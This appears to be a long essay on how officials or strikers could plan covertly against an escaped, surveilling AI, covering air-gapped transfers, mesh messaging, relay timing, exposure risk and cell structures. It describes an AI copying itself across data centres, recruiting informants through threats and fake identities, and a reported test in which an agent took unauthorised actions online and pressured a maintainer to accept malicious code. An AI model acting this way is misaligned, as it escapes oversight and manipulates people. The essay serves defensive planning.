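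An AI might have more use for these signals than human spies did. A spy has to place a receiver near the target, while an AI that has compromised the phones in the next office may be able to use them as receivers. But the laboratory figures assume good conditions. Park and colleagues list the absence of interference among the assumptions behind such attacks, and walls, distance and shielding all weaken the signals.

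Radio signals can also carry data into an air-gapped device. Staat and colleagues sent data by radio to small devices that had no radio receiver, at 1,000 bits a second over 20 metres and up to 100,000 bits a second in some tests. All 14 devices they examined, including a drone and several devices for storing cryptocurrency, picked up radio signals. Malware planted at the factory could therefore receive new instructions later. These were simple devices running the researchers' own code, so the result may not apply to an office computer.

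The table suggests that the officials should keep the most important details off the computer, because a leak that would take years to transmit the whole plan could transmit the hour of the operation overnight. Twelve people can memorize an hour and a building.

### Carrying a document between two sites

The officials will sometimes have to move a file that is too long to retype. For example, they might want to send a 2-megabyte report from one isolated computer to another 40 kilometres away, with somebody inspecting the drive at each end. The times below are assumptions, and real inspections could take much longer.

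| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Copy the report to a new drive and record it | 10 minutes |
| Inspect the drive before it leaves | 30 minutes |
| Find a courier and drive to the other site | 90 minutes |
| Inspect the drive on a separate computer | 60 minutes |
| Copy the report to the second isolated computer | 10 minutes |
| Total | 3 hours 20 minutes |

A network connection running at 20 million bits a second would deliver the same report in 0.8 seconds, so the drive takes 15,000 times as long. A question and its answer take 6 hours 40 minutes by drive, even if everyone reads and replies instantly. If the inspectors work normal hours, the officials can manage one exchange a day, so the five rounds they need for a diagnosis would take a working week.

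Most of the delay doesn't depend on the size of the file. A 2-terabyte drive full of logs makes the same journey in 90 minutes. Copying the logs on and off the drive and reading them through at each inspection takes four passes, each lasting 2.8 hours at 200 megabytes a second. The whole transfer takes about 14 hours, compared with 44 hours over a connection running at 100 million bits a second. With these assumptions, carrying the drive is faster for anything above 200 gigabytes. The officials may therefore be able to move the evidence efficiently, even though discussing it is slow.

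### Radio and phone-to-phone applications

Radio is much faster than a courier and doesn't need the internet. Amateur radio operators can talk across a city or an ocean with their own equipment. But many countries forbid amateurs to encrypt what they say, so anyone in range can understand them. Hobbyists have also connected many shortwave receivers to the internet, where anybody can tune them, so an AI wouldn't need its own receiver. Amateur radio is suitable for announcements that don't need to be kept from the AI. Like backup radio run by governments, it mainly helps when the network has stopped working.

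The same is true of mesh applications, which pass a message between nearby phones by Bluetooth or Wi-Fi until it reaches its recipient. People use these applications when governments cut off the internet. *Distributed Intelligent Ad Hoc Routing Agents for Communication at Protests* (Schmidheiser and Radenkovic, 2026) reports 271 such shutdowns in 2025, a count it attributes to the campaign group Access Now. An AI that only monitors communications leaves the internet running, so planners gain little from an application that works without it. If the AI took control of the network and cut people off, a mesh would become much more useful.

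Bridgefy, which protesters in Hong Kong used in 2019, shows how badly such an application can fail. *Strong Anonymity for Mesh Messaging* (2022) recounts that researchers found attacks that completely broke its security and anonymity. An attacker could read messages, impersonate any user, and shut down the entire network with one malicious message. Bridgefy then adopted the encryption method of Signal, a well-regarded messaging application, but this did not fix many of the metadata problems, and other researchers found further flaws. According to *Distributed Accountability in Democracy* (2025), Bridgefy had also failed to cope with heavy traffic at protests.

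Jack Dorsey, a co-founder of Twitter, released a newer application called Bitchat in July 2025. He soon had to warn users not to rely on its security until somebody had reviewed it, according to ITC.ua's *Safe Bitchat messenger from the creator of Twitter*. In *Building secure messaging is hard* (2025), Trail of Bits agreed with critics that Bitchat's flaws were fundamental and told people not to use it for sensitive messages in that state. Protesters in Nepal used it anyway that year.

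Bitchat has since improved. BARGHEST's *BitChat cache poisoning* describes an audit that found one serious vulnerability, which the developers fixed on 28 January 2026, and no others that would materially affect the app's use during an internet shutdown. The audit provides little evidence about whether Bitchat would protect people whose phones an AI had already compromised. Bitchat can also send messages over the internet when a connection is available, and an AI watching the network would then see that traffic.

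Briar, another such application, uses the Tor network when the internet is working. Tor hides who is talking to whom by passing messages through several computers, but it is vulnerable to anyone who can watch traffic across the whole network, which is close to what this scenario assumes. Without the internet, Briar relays messages only over direct connections, according to *FoSAM* (2026), so it can't send them through strangers' devices.

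Even a well-designed mesh application does not protect the phone itself. If the AI has compromised one phone in twenty at random, there is a 72% chance that it can read the messages of a group of 25 people (1 − 0.95²⁵). In a crowd of 100 phones that relay one another's messages, the chance that at least one is compromised is over 99%. Encryption would stop that phone from reading other people's messages, but the phone could still record when they passed and which phones were nearby.

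Each phone's short range also limits how far a mesh can reach. Schmidheiser and Radenkovic simulated 100 phones with a range of 10 metres in several kinds of protest. With plenty of memory on each phone, messages in a march or a human chain took about four to six minutes to reach 90% of their recipients. In one kind of blockade, where people often stood 10 metres or more apart, no message reached everyone. They also describe Anix, a system designed for larger areas, which may take close to a day to reach 90% of the network.

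A city is much harder to cover than a protest. If a city has 10,000 residents per square kilometre and one in a hundred runs the application, their phones would be about 100 metres apart on average, ten times the simulated range. Messages could still spread as people moved around, but more slowly. A mesh would therefore be more useful to the strikers for communicating on a picket line than for organising the strike across a country.

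Phone makers could also switch the mesh off by accident or on purpose. Sacra's *OS Control Threatens Mesh Messaging*, which is investor research, notes that Bitchat works only as long as Apple and Google let applications use Bluetooth in the background. Small dedicated radios avoid this dependence, but an informal code review, *MeshCore Security & Bug Audit* (2026), found that a single message of the maximum length could crash radios running the MeshCore software and that a rapid burst could leave them unable to receive anything. An AI could exploit these faults only if it had access to a transmitter.

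### Which tasks need a computer

The officials don't need a computer for names, roles, the choice of building or the hour, and using one would only add ways for those details to leak. Two officials also don't need one to make a one-time pad for ten short messages. They can draw the letters by hand in less than three hours, and malware can't make those letters predictable.

Searching the logs justifies using a computer, because twelve people can't read ten million lines in a few days. Modelling the power grid and drafting a long legal order may justify one too, though the officials could do much of both before a crisis. Logs are the riskiest files to bring in because they come from systems that the AI may control, so it may have altered them or hidden malware in them. The officials should therefore examine the logs on one computer, write the plan on another or by hand, and carry only a short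 printed summary between the two.

A simpler use of an isolated computer is to print the strikers' leaflets. An ordinary office printer, at 20 pages a minute, can print 258 copies of a one-page leaflet in 13 minutes, as many as samizdat typists made by typing a text 43 times. A leak from the computer would do little harm unless it revealed who wrote the leaflet.

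## Calculating how long a plan takes to spread and change

Printing leaflets takes minutes, but handing them out across a whole country may take weeks. The time depends mostly on how many people each person tells and how long that takes. A simple model gives a rough estimate and shows why changing a plan takes longer than spreading it.

### Spreading a message in rounds

Suppose one person starts a plan by briefing five others face to face. Each of those five briefs five more, and so on, with each person briefing only five. The number of new people each member briefs, here five, is the fan-out. In each round, all the newest members do their briefing. Three days per round gives each member time to find five people alone, explain the plan and answer questions.

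After n rounds, the total is 1 + 5 + 5² + … + 5ⁿ, which equals (5ⁿ⁺¹ − 1) ÷ 4.

| Rounds | Day | New members in that round | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 25 | 31 |
| 4 | 12 | 625 | 781 |
| 6 | 18 | 15,625 | 19,531 |
| 7 | 21 | 78,125 | 97,656 |
| 8 | 24 | 390,625 | 488,281 |

Seven rounds reach just under 100,000 people, so reaching 100,000 takes eight rounds, or 24 days. Fewer than 1,000 people hear of the plan in the first two weeks, and four fifths of the members hear of it in the last three days.

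Some briefings will fail because the person refuses, or agrees and then tells nobody. If one in five fails, each member brings in four people instead of five, and reaching 100,000 people takes nine rounds, or 27 days. The delay is only three days because the membership grows quickly. But if more than four in five fail, each member brings in less than one new person on average, and the message eventually stops spreading.

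A plan doesn't necessarily spread faster when each member briefs more people. If five briefings take three days, ten probably take six, and reaching 100,000 people then takes five rounds and 30 days. If each member briefs only two people, in 1.2 days, reaching everyone takes 16 rounds but only about 19 days. However, the last people then hear a version that has been retold 16 times, instead of eight times when each member briefs five.

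The model also assumes that every briefing reaches somebody new, but friends tend to share friends. If half of the people a member approaches have already heard about the plan, the effective fan-out is 2.5 and the plan takes 39 days.

### Changing the plan

Suppose somebody in the eighth layer notices that the chosen date is a public holiday. She tells the person who briefed her, who tells the person who briefed him, and so on. The question takes eight steps of three days each, or 24 days, to reach the person who started the plan, and the answer takes another 24 days to come back down. The exchange takes 48 days, twice as long as the plan took to spread. Bin Laden waited longer than that for some replies.

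A single question might travel faster than a full briefing. At one day per step, the round trip would take 16 days. But if one member in a hundred has a question, a network of 488,281 members would have nearly 4,900 questions. At five minutes each, the person at the top would need about 51 eight-hour days to answer them all. Members in the middle would have to answer most questions themselves, and different branches would end up with different answers.

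Corrections also spread slowly. Twelve days after the person at the top changes the date, 781 people know the new one and 487,500 still expect the old one. If the change goes out less than 24 days before the original date, some people will strike on the wrong day.

A relay can therefore spread a fixed message reasonably well but is hopeless for negotiation. The difference matters to both running examples.

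| | A dozen officials | A million strikers |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed message by relay | 6 days | 27 days |
| One question and its answer | 12 days | 54 days |
| Five questions, each depending on the last answer | 60 days | 270 days |
| The same five questions in one room | One evening | Impossible |

The officials should meet in person, because even a small relay of messages would use up the few days they have. Once they agree, each can brief the few engineers or guards who need instructions, which takes one more round.

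The strikers can't meet, so a small group has to settle the demand and the date before the message goes out. That group can save weeks by answering the obvious questions in the message, for example by saying that hospital staff should stay at work. But each addition makes the message harder to pass on correctly.

### Letters and emails between acquaintances

The best-known evidence on how often people pass a message along comes from experiments in which volunteers tried to reach a stranger through people they knew. In *An Experimental Study of the Small World Problem* (1969), Travers and Milgram described giving folders to 296 volunteers in Nebraska and the Boston area. The folders had to reach a stockbroker in Sharon, Massachusetts. Each holder could post the folder only to someone they knew by first name, and was supposed to choose a person more likely to know the stockbroker. 217 volunteers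 sent theirs on, and 64 folders arrived after passing through 5.2 intermediaries on average. At each step, roughly a quarter of the holders failed to send the folder on.

In a later experiment, Dodds, Muhamad and Watts asked people to reach one of 18 targets in 13 countries by email, and gave each holder two weeks to forward the message (*An experimental study of search in global social networks*, 2003). The Sun Journal reported that participants started 24,163 chains, of which 384 (1.6%) reached their targets. After the first step, about 37% of recipients passed the message on.

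Differences at each step compound. If 75% of people pass a message on, about 18% of chains survive six steps, but if 37% do, only about 0.26% survive. In both experiments each holder chose one recipient, so a single uninterested person usually ended the chain, though the email experiment let the previous sender try somebody else. Running the model with these rates instead of the invented ones shows that a relay with a fan-out of five is much less fragile.

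| Briefings that succeed | New members per briefer | Time to reach 100,000 | Time to reach a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 5 | 24 days | 27 days |
| Four in five | 4 | 27 days | 30 days |
| 75%, as with the letters | 3.75 | 27 days | 33 days |
| 37%, as with the emails | 1.85 | 54 days | 66 days |

The last row doesn't account for bad luck. At 37%, a plan started by one person has about a 15% chance of dying out, usually because the first few people don't pass it on. If three people start it separately, the chance that all three attempts die out is below half a percent.

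Neither experiment resembles a secret plan among willing people. The volunteers had little reason to care whether the stockbroker got his folder, and Watts told the Sun Journal that most of the email chains ended because people lost interest. Dodds and colleagues conclude that success depends heavily on people's incentives. Someone who believes that an AI threatens her children has a much stronger reason to pass a message on, but also more to fear. The rate for a real plan could therefore be higher or lower than either experiment found.

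The participants also had nothing to hide. Each folder in the 1969 experiment contained a list of everyone who had handled it, which would be disastrous in a clandestine network. Neither experiment supports the assumption of three days per round. The email study set a deadline of two weeks, and if every round took that long, eight rounds would take 112 days.

These experiments are more relevant to the officials if they need to find a particular stranger, such as an engineer who knows a building's cables. Participants in successful email chains relied more on professional contacts than those in failed chains did. They chose 37% of recipients because their profession was similar to the target's, compared with 8% in failed chains. The officials would therefore do better to ask someone in the engineer's industry than to ask their closest friends, even though they probably trust their friends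 more.

Researchers disagree about whether the failed chains stopped because people lost interest or because many people cannot find a short route to a distant stranger. In *Social Search in “Small-World” Experiments*, Goel, Muhamad and Watts (2009) analysed the 2003 data and a second email experiment, in which only 61 of 56,033 chains succeeded. They estimate that if nobody had dropped out, about half of all chains would have finished within six or seven steps, but some would have been very long. Seven steps at three days each take three weeks, which is another reason to find the engineer before the crisis.

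### The Great Fear of 1789

The Great Fear offers evidence about speed, which the letter experiments don't. Between 20 July and 6 August 1789, a rumour spread across most of France that armed bands were coming and aristocrats were plotting to suppress the French Revolution. People formed militias, which turned on the landowners when no armed bands appeared.

In a 2025 *Nature* study, Stefano Zapperi and colleagues reconstructed how the rumour spread. Popular Science's *Rumors spread like viruses. The French Revolution proved it* explains that they worked from dated letters and accounts that the historian Georges Lefebvre had collected almost a century earlier. They placed these reports on a map of the roads of the time and fitted a model that epidemiologists use for infectious diseases. According to Scimex's *Social science*, a media release about the study, the rumour travelled about 45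 kilometres a day along the roads and peaked on 30 July.

This speed shows a weakness in the relay model, which includes the number of people but not where they live. At three days per round, the message would have to travel 135 kilometres each round to keep up with the Great Fear. If members brief only people who live within 15 kilometres of them, the message travels at most 120 kilometres in eight rounds. The rumour of 1789 covered that distance in under three days. A national strike would therefore need some members to carry the message to other regions early. Modern transport makes that easy but leaves traces.

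However, the rumour was easier to spread than a secret plan, because frightened people could shout it in the street without checking whether listeners were trustworthy or getting them to agree to anything. The reports also cover only places where unrest occurred and someone recorded it, so places where the rumour failed may be missing. The figure of 45 kilometres a day is therefore better evidence of how fast news can travel than of how fast people can recruit one another.

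The study also doesn't show that people passed the rumour on face to face. About 40% of the affected places were near a postal relay, so letters may have carried some of it. This is uncertain, though, because Albertus and Gay (2025) found more rural rebellion in pre-revolutionary France where the state opened new horse-post relays, but attribute this mainly to state activity there, such as conscription and tax enforcement. A good fit with an epidemic model doesn't show that the rumour spread face to face either, because *Epidemiological modeling of the 2005 French riots* (2017) reports remarkable agreement between a similar model and riots that happened when people had television and mobile phones.

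Parent and Bastidon, two members of the team, argue in *Epidémiologie de la Grande Peur* (2025) that people adapted their actions to local property law. Where a lord had to prove his title to the land, burning his papers could end his claims, and attacks on property were most common in those regions. Elsewhere, peasants could ask the lord to renounce his rights in writing. If this interpretation is right, people who share a purpose and know their local circumstances can adjust a plan without asking anyone at the centre. But the people in 1789 were pursuing their own interests and had no common timetable. Strikers could decide for themselves how to picket a particular factory, but they would still need to stop work on an agreed date.

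### How a message changes as people retell it

A person who retells a plan may leave something out or get it wrong. If each retelling has a 2% chance of changing the date, 15% of the people in the last layer will have the wrong date after eight retellings (1 − 0.98⁸), and 28% will after the 16 retellings of the two-person version. Early mistakes affect the most people. If one of the first five members gets the date wrong, so will everyone below that member, for a total of 97,656 people.

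Mistakes about the diagnosis are harder to catch than a wrong date because they aren't random. People who pass on information about a risk tend to keep what fits their first impression and neglect the rest, according to *Acute Stress Reduces the Social Amplification of Risk Perception*. An official who already blames the AI for a power cut may forget to mention a storm that night, so each later listener hears a more one-sided case.

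A warning also has to compete with reassurance. In *Collective communication and behaviour in response to uncertain ‘Danger’ in network experiments*, participants could signal safety or danger to their neighbours in a network before a simulated disaster that might not strike. False reassurances spread faster than true warnings. In a related experiment, *Individual and collective learning in groups facing danger*, false reassurances spread further than true warnings the first time people faced a disaster, but true warnings spread further in later rounds. This supports holding drills, although sending a signal in a game is much easier than persuading a sceptical neighbour that an AI has escaped.

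Writing the message down prevents most of these errors, because the tenth reader sees the same words as the first, but the AI or anyone working for it could find the written copy. Planners who prefer speech can ask each listener to repeat the message back. If this catches nine mistakes in ten, the error rate per retelling falls from 2% to 0.2%, and only 1.6% of the last layer has the wrong date. Giving the weekday as well as the date also helps listeners catch mistakes. Someone who hears "Monday 15 June" when the 15th is a Tuesday knows there is a mistake.

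Hearing the message from a second person also helps. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study* cites an experiment in which people passed on information better after learning it once from each of two people than after learning it twice from the same one. If two branches of the relay each have a 15% chance of carrying the wrong date, and their errors are independent, both are wrong only about 2% of the time. A person who hears two different dates at least knows to ask. But the extra conversations take time, and they don't help if both branches got the date from the same mistaken person.

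### When a slow plan can still work

Nobody has measured how fast an AI would notice and counter a human plan. It could probably read a transcript and draw conclusions within minutes of getting it, but acting on them may take longer. Copying a one-terabyte model to another data centre takes a little over two hours at a billion bits a second, and recruiting someone to guard a building might take days. The relay would complete two rounds and reach 31 people in seven days, the period that the independent analysis of the Hugging Face attack covered.

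If the AI discovers the officials' plan, hurrying won't help them, because the AI can copy itself in less time than even one evening's discussion takes. They have to finish before it notices anything, during the short period when it still runs in one place. A relay that takes 60 days to settle five questions would almost certainly outlast that period, while a single meeting might not.

The strikers can tolerate an AI that knows the date, but they can't correct a false message quickly. If the AI paid someone to say that the strike was off, a correction would take up to 27 days to reach everyone. The strikers could protect themselves by agreeing from the start to ignore any cancellation, but then they couldn't cancel the strike if the government shut the AI down the week before.

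Slow communication matters much less if loss of control emerges gradually, as the Institute for Security and Technology expects, and the takeover unfolds over years. In two years, a relay of eight layers could spread a plan and then complete 14 rounds of question and answer (24 + 14 × 48 = 696 days). In 90 days it could spread the plan and complete one round, and in 30 days it could only spread the plan.

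A plan has to change at least as fast as the facts it depends on. If the AI moves to new data centres every month, a list of buildings that takes 48 days to revise will always be out of date. A plan to keep enough power-station workers willing to strike might need revising only once a year, as long as robots aren't replacing those workers. A plan that takes longer also gives members more time to make a mistake that exposes it.

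## How group size raises the risk of exposure

Each new member is another person who could make such a mistake. A short formula shows how quickly the risk grows.

Let N be the number of members, and let p, the exposure probability, be the chance that the AI learns of a particular member's part in the plan in a given week. Each member stays hidden with probability 1 − p. If the members' risks are independent, all of them stay hidden with probability (1 − p)^N, so the AI discovers at least one with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N.

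Suppose that p is one in a thousand.

| Members | Chance that the AI discovers at least one in a week |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | Over 99.99% |

Nobody knows the real value of p, which would depend on how much the AI can monitor and how careful people are. When the risk is small, it is close to N × p, so doubling the group roughly doubles the risk.

Keeping a secret for longer has the same effect as telling more people. Twelve officials who keep a secret for four weeks run the same 4.7% risk of exposure as 48 people who keep it for one week. If each official briefs three guards or engineers at the start, the group has 48 members for all four weeks and the risk rises to 17.5%. If the officials brief these 36 people on the last day instead, the risk is only 5.2%, but they have no time to replace anyone who refuses.

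A relay has the opposite problem, because most people have to hear about the plan early enough to tell others. If each person tells five more and each round takes three days, the chance that the AI has discovered somebody is about 8% on day 12, 34% on day 15 and 88% on day 18. The plan has reached 19,531 people by day 18, so the AI will probably know about it before a fifth of the intended 100,000 members do.

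### When members' risks differ or overlap

The formula treats each member's risk as independent, but members often share a weakness. Suppose 1,000 members all use the same model of phone, and the only danger is a one in a thousand chance that the AI has found a flaw in it. The chance that the AI discovers anyone is then 0.1% instead of 63%, but if it discovers one member, it discovers all of them. The average number of discovered members is one in both cases.

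The officials fail if the AI discovers even one of them, so they would be safer sharing one good precaution than using twelve different but equally good ones. But a large organisation that can survive losing a few members should avoid depending on a single precaution.

Some members are also more likely to be exposed than others. If a group has 99 careful members, each with a one in 10,000 chance of exposure, and one careless member with a one in ten chance, the group's risk is 10.9%. Without the careless member, it would be 1%. Leaving out one unsuitable person can therefore reduce the risk more than asking everyone else to be more careful, as long as the group can tell who that person is.

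Finally, discovering one member doesn't always reveal the plan. A guard may know only that he should open a gate at six o'clock. An investigator who knew nothing else could learn little from this, but an AI that already suspected an attempt to isolate the building might be able to work out the plan.

### Grimes's model of how long conspiracies last

*On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) is the best-known attempt to estimate p from real cases. Grimes wanted to show that some popular conspiracy theories, such as the claim that NASA faked the moon landings, would require too many people to keep quiet for too long.

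His model treats leaks as random events that occur at a steady average rate. For a group of constant size N, the chance of exposure after t years is 1 − e^(−t × (1 − (1 − p)^N)), where p is now the chance per year that a given member leaks the secret, deliberately or by accident. He estimated p from three secrets that came out, assuming that each had at least a 50% chance of exposure by the time it did.

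| Secret | People | Years until exposure | Estimated p per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, a US surveillance programme | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 in a million |
| The Tuskegee study, which denied Black men treatment for syphilis | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 in a million |
| Unsound forensic work at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 245 in a million |

Using the lowest estimate, Grimes calculated that a group could have at most about 2,500 members to keep the risk of exposure below 5% for five years, or 1,257 for ten years. With the estimate from the FBI case, the same formula allows only 42 members for five years and 21 for ten. These limits differ about sixtyfold, so planners can't use the estimates to determine how large their group may be.

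The paper also contained a mathematical error, which a reader reported three days after publication (nmrqip, 2016, *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*). For groups that shrink as members die or leave, Grimes's curves showed the chance of exposure rising and then falling. But a secret that has come out can't become secret again, so the chance that it has come out by a given date can never fall over time. *Correction* (Grimes, 2016) fixed this by adding up the risk over time, and the new curves only rise. In the corrected results, a group of about 1,328 people with an average age of 40, who recruit nobody after the event they are hiding, passes a 5% chance of exposure within ten years. The results for groups of constant size didn't change.

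The model has another problem with large groups. Grimes estimated in 2016 that 714,000 drug company employees hiding a cure for cancer would take 3.17 years to reach a 95% chance of exposure. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021) put the figure at 45 weeks for about 887,000 such employees, with nearly the same leak rate per person. Most of the difference comes from his switch from years to weeks. Grimes uses 1 − (1 − p)^N as the average number of leaks per period, but that expression is a probability and can't exceed one, while a large group could average more than one leak per period. Counting in years therefore limits even an enormous group to an average of one leak a year. The problem barely affects small groups.

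*Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (Hagen, 2022) argues that the data can't support Grimes's model. Grimes could study only secrets that came out, not those that people kept, which probably makes p too high. He also counted every employee of an institution as knowing its secret, which makes p too low. If only 300 of the 30,000 employees at the National Security Agency (NSA) knew about PRISM, for example, p would be about a hundred times higher. Nobody knows which error is larger.

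Hagen also denies that one leak is enough to expose a conspiracy. NSA employees had revealed parts of the agency's surveillance before Edward Snowden did, but with little effect, because they had less proof. This is a good objection to using the model for public scandals, but it offers planners here little reassurance, because an AI could act on a suspicion that no newspaper would print.

Hagen also points out that many conspiracies need secrecy only until they have achieved their purpose, which favours the officials because theirs takes days. But Grimes deliberately left out discovery by outsiders, which is the officials' main danger. The earlier examples used a risk of one in a thousand per week, over 200 times his highest estimate, and even that could be too low for people under constant surveillance.

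### Secrecy and efficiency

A group can lower its risk by communicating less, but members who hardly communicate can't coordinate. *The influence of secrecy on the communication structure of covert networks* (Lindelauf, Borm and Hamers, 2009) uses game theory to look for the best compromise. It scores each possible network on secrecy and on how well information flows. *A review of mechanistic and data-driven models of terrorism and radicalization* (2019) explains that the best network is the one with the highest product of the two scores.

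Suppose the AI has discovered one of the twelve officials, chosen at random, and then has a certain chance of finding each of that person's contacts. The secrecy score is the average share of the group that stays hidden. The information score is one divided by the average number of steps a message takes between two members. Every message takes one step if all twelve talk to one another, but the average is 1.83 steps if everyone talks only to a coordinator.

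| Chance that the AI finds each contact | Score if all twelve talk to one another | Score if everyone talks only to a coordinator |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.83 | 0.49 |
| 50% | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 0.43 |

It is better for all members to communicate with each other if the AI would miss most contacts, and to communicate through a coordinator if it would find most of them. Lindelauf and colleagues also find that these two structures are best when every member is equally likely to be discovered.

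A coordinator meets more people than anyone else and is probably easier to discover. Lindelauf and colleagues find that when the risk depends on a member's position, the best networks are either rings with extra links or wheels, in which each member talks to two neighbours and one person in the middle. If planners care most about the longest delay between any two members, a windmill (small groups that share one central member) comes close to the best.

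These results depend on multiplying the two scores, which gives secrecy and efficiency equal weight. The officials might give more weight to efficiency, because they have one difficult decision to make and little time. A group that had to stay hidden for years would give more weight to secrecy.

Price-fixing offers some evidence about which structures survive. In the 1950s, American makers of heavy electrical equipment secretly agreed on prices. According to Reason's *The Great Electrical Equipment Conspiracy*, a judge jailed seven executives in 1961 and gave 23 others suspended sentences. A 1993 study by Wayne Baker and Robert Faulkner, summarised in Open Science ASAP's *Review of “The Social Organization of Conspiracy”*, compared three of these conspiracies. The conspiracy over turbines, the most complex product, was the most centralised, although theories of legal business predict that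 complex work goes best with decentralised communication. The conspiracies over switchgear and transformers handled routine orders and were more decentralised.

People in the decentralised conspiracies were more likely to be found guilty, as were people with many contacts, whatever the structure, and top executives in the centralised turbine conspiracy. This suggests that centralisation protected ordinary participants better than it protected leaders. It also supports settling the officials' diagnosis in one small meeting, since the diagnosis is their most complex task.

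The evidence is thin, though, because it covers three conspiracies in one industry, and prosecutors who relied on witnesses probably found different people than an AI searching records would have. *How a cartel operates* (Ponce and Roldán, 2017) found that a cartel of graphite electrode makers was organised differently, as a decentralised network with few links, perhaps because its designers wanted to limit communication for safety.

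Crossley points out that real covert networks vary considerably with their circumstances. Researchers' maps of them are also incomplete. *In the Shadow of Silence* (2025) warns that observers may miss or misinterpret links and that few people have studied the resulting biases. The models can show planners what they gain and lose by adding a contact, but they probably won't identify the best network for a real group.

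### What cells protect and what they cost

A cell is a small group whose members know one another and few or no other participants. If the AI discovers one member and forces him to talk, he can name few or no people outside his cell.

Dividing an organisation into cells limits the damage from exposure but doesn't make exposure less likely. Suppose 1,000 members form 100 cells of ten. With p at one in a thousand, the AI still has a 63% chance of discovering at least one member in a week. On average it discovers one, and if he names his whole cell, the organisation loses about ten people instead of all 1,000.

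This helps an organisation that can continue without ten of its members, but it doesn't help the officials much, because their plan fails once the AI learns of it, even if the other names stay secret.

Cells also make cooperation harder. If twelve officials form three cells of four, only 18 of the 66 pairs can talk directly. An engineer who knows about a backup cable may be in a different cell from the official drafting the order, and neither will know that the other exists. Her warning has to go to her cell's contact, then to a coordinator, another contact and finally the official. At three days a step, this takes 12 days. A cell that loses its contact is cut off, and giving it a second contact restores some of the risk that the cells removed.

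The main weakness of cells against an AI is that they only limit what members can reveal under questioning. An AI that can reconstruct meetings from phone locations can find links without questioning anyone. If each meeting between a cell's contact and the coordinator has a 10% chance of revealing their link, the AI has a 52% chance of finding it after seven meetings. With 100 cells, it would link about half of them to the coordinator after seven meetings each.

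Researchers already design methods for detecting covert networks. *Network Detection Theory and Performance* (2013) describes these networks as loosely connected cells with different functions, such as finance, planning and logistics, and presents a mathematical model for detecting them within a much larger set of ordinary contacts. Because members are rare among the people being monitored, the search is hard until the AI has identified the first one.

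A network could be designed to mislead some of these methods. Investigators often look for leaders by measuring who has the most contacts or the shortest routes to everyone else. Wooldridge and his co-authors found a network structure that partly hides leaders from such measures while still letting them influence the group. However, they also proved that choosing the best links to add to an existing network is NP-complete, which means no known method solves every large case quickly. An existing group would have trouble disguising itself, especially if the AI has records from before the group began to hide.

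*Law-Enforcement Disruption of a Drug Importation Network* (Morselli and Petit, 2007) describes a two-year investigation in which Montreal police intercepted a drug network's communications and seized 11 shipments, but made no arrests until the final phase. The network became more decentralised under this pressure. Morselli and Petit suggest that its flexibility, which researchers usually consider a strength, may have contributed to its eventual collapse.

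An AI could use the same strategy by blocking a group's actions and leaving its members free. Every time they reorganised, they would contact new people and reveal more links. A failed plan with no arrests therefore doesn't show that nobody is watching.

### Recruitment and pressure by an AI

Even if the AI can't hear a meeting, it might recruit somebody who attends. The methods Karnofsky lists in Cold Takes include threats, manipulation, deception and genuine promises. An AI might say that AIs will probably end up in charge and will treat their helpers better. This promise would be more convincing if the AI already seemed to be winning, so a group that loses hope becomes easier to recruit from.

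An AI that ran millions of copies of itself could assign one to every person it wanted to influence. Suppose it approaches all 5,000 people in a country who could help to isolate a data centre, and 1% agree to inform. It gains 50 informants, with an 11% chance (1 − 0.99¹²) that they include at least one of the twelve officials. But 4,950 people refuse, and some of them will report the approach. An AI that wants to stay hidden would have to approach fewer people or pretend to be somebody else.

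*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on how persuasive AI systems are. It reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with an AI or a human, and rated it again. The AI moved opinions 8.2 points more than ordinary people did, 5.6 points more than the winners of a persuasion tournament, and 4.6 points more than elite debaters, including four world champions.

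The debaters could choose the issues, prepare in advance and earn cash prizes. In a second experiment, 43 of them also practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place, but the AI still beat them by 4.1 points. In a final experiment, the AI was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to donate real money to Save the Children.

This is much easier than persuading an official to betray her colleagues. The conversations were short, the participants had volunteered to talk, and changing one's mind about a policy requires no sacrifice. The donations are stronger evidence because people gave up real money, but most people already approve of giving to a children's charity.

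The experiments also suggest a partial defence. The debaters took 95 seconds to write a reply of about 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that this advantage came from supplying large amounts of information quickly. An AI that had to work through a human informant in a face-to-face meeting might lose much of it, although the experiments tested only written conversations. Members who don't debate the plan with anyone online would give the AI fewer chances to use its speed.

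An AI has also tried to pressure a real person. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, ran a hacking challenge 122 times with several models and found that agents took unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 runs. It counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the most serious case, in July 2026, an agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project. According to Scientific American, it researched the project's maintainers, then created fake online identities and used them to pressure one maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused.

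This shows that an AI agent can adopt such a tactic without anyone telling it to, but one failed attempt isn't enough to estimate how often it would work. According to AISI's technical paper, which Willison quotes, it is uncertain whether the agent knew that the maintainer was real. A misaligned AI that had read years of a person's messages would know far more about what that person fears or wants.

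One source using several identities can mislead planners because people tend to trust a claim more when several others seem to agree with it. An official who receives five messages urging her to postpone the operation may have heard from only one source. A rule that people may change the plan only in person, with others they already know, would make such messages useless, but it wouldn't stop an informant who attends the meeting.

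### Mistrust inside the group

Members who know that the AI may have recruited somebody will begin to suspect one another. A late delivery or a member who asks too many questions may look like evidence of betrayal. If the AI blocks one of the group's actions, members may assume that somebody informed on them, even if the AI learned of the plan from location records.

Finding an informant is hard for the same reason that the AI has trouble finding planners among ordinary people. Suppose a group of 100 contains one informant, and questioning members exposes an informant 90% of the time but wrongly incriminates 5% of loyal members. The group would probably catch the informant, but it would also accuse about five loyal members. Those five know about the plan and would then have a reason to resent the people running it.

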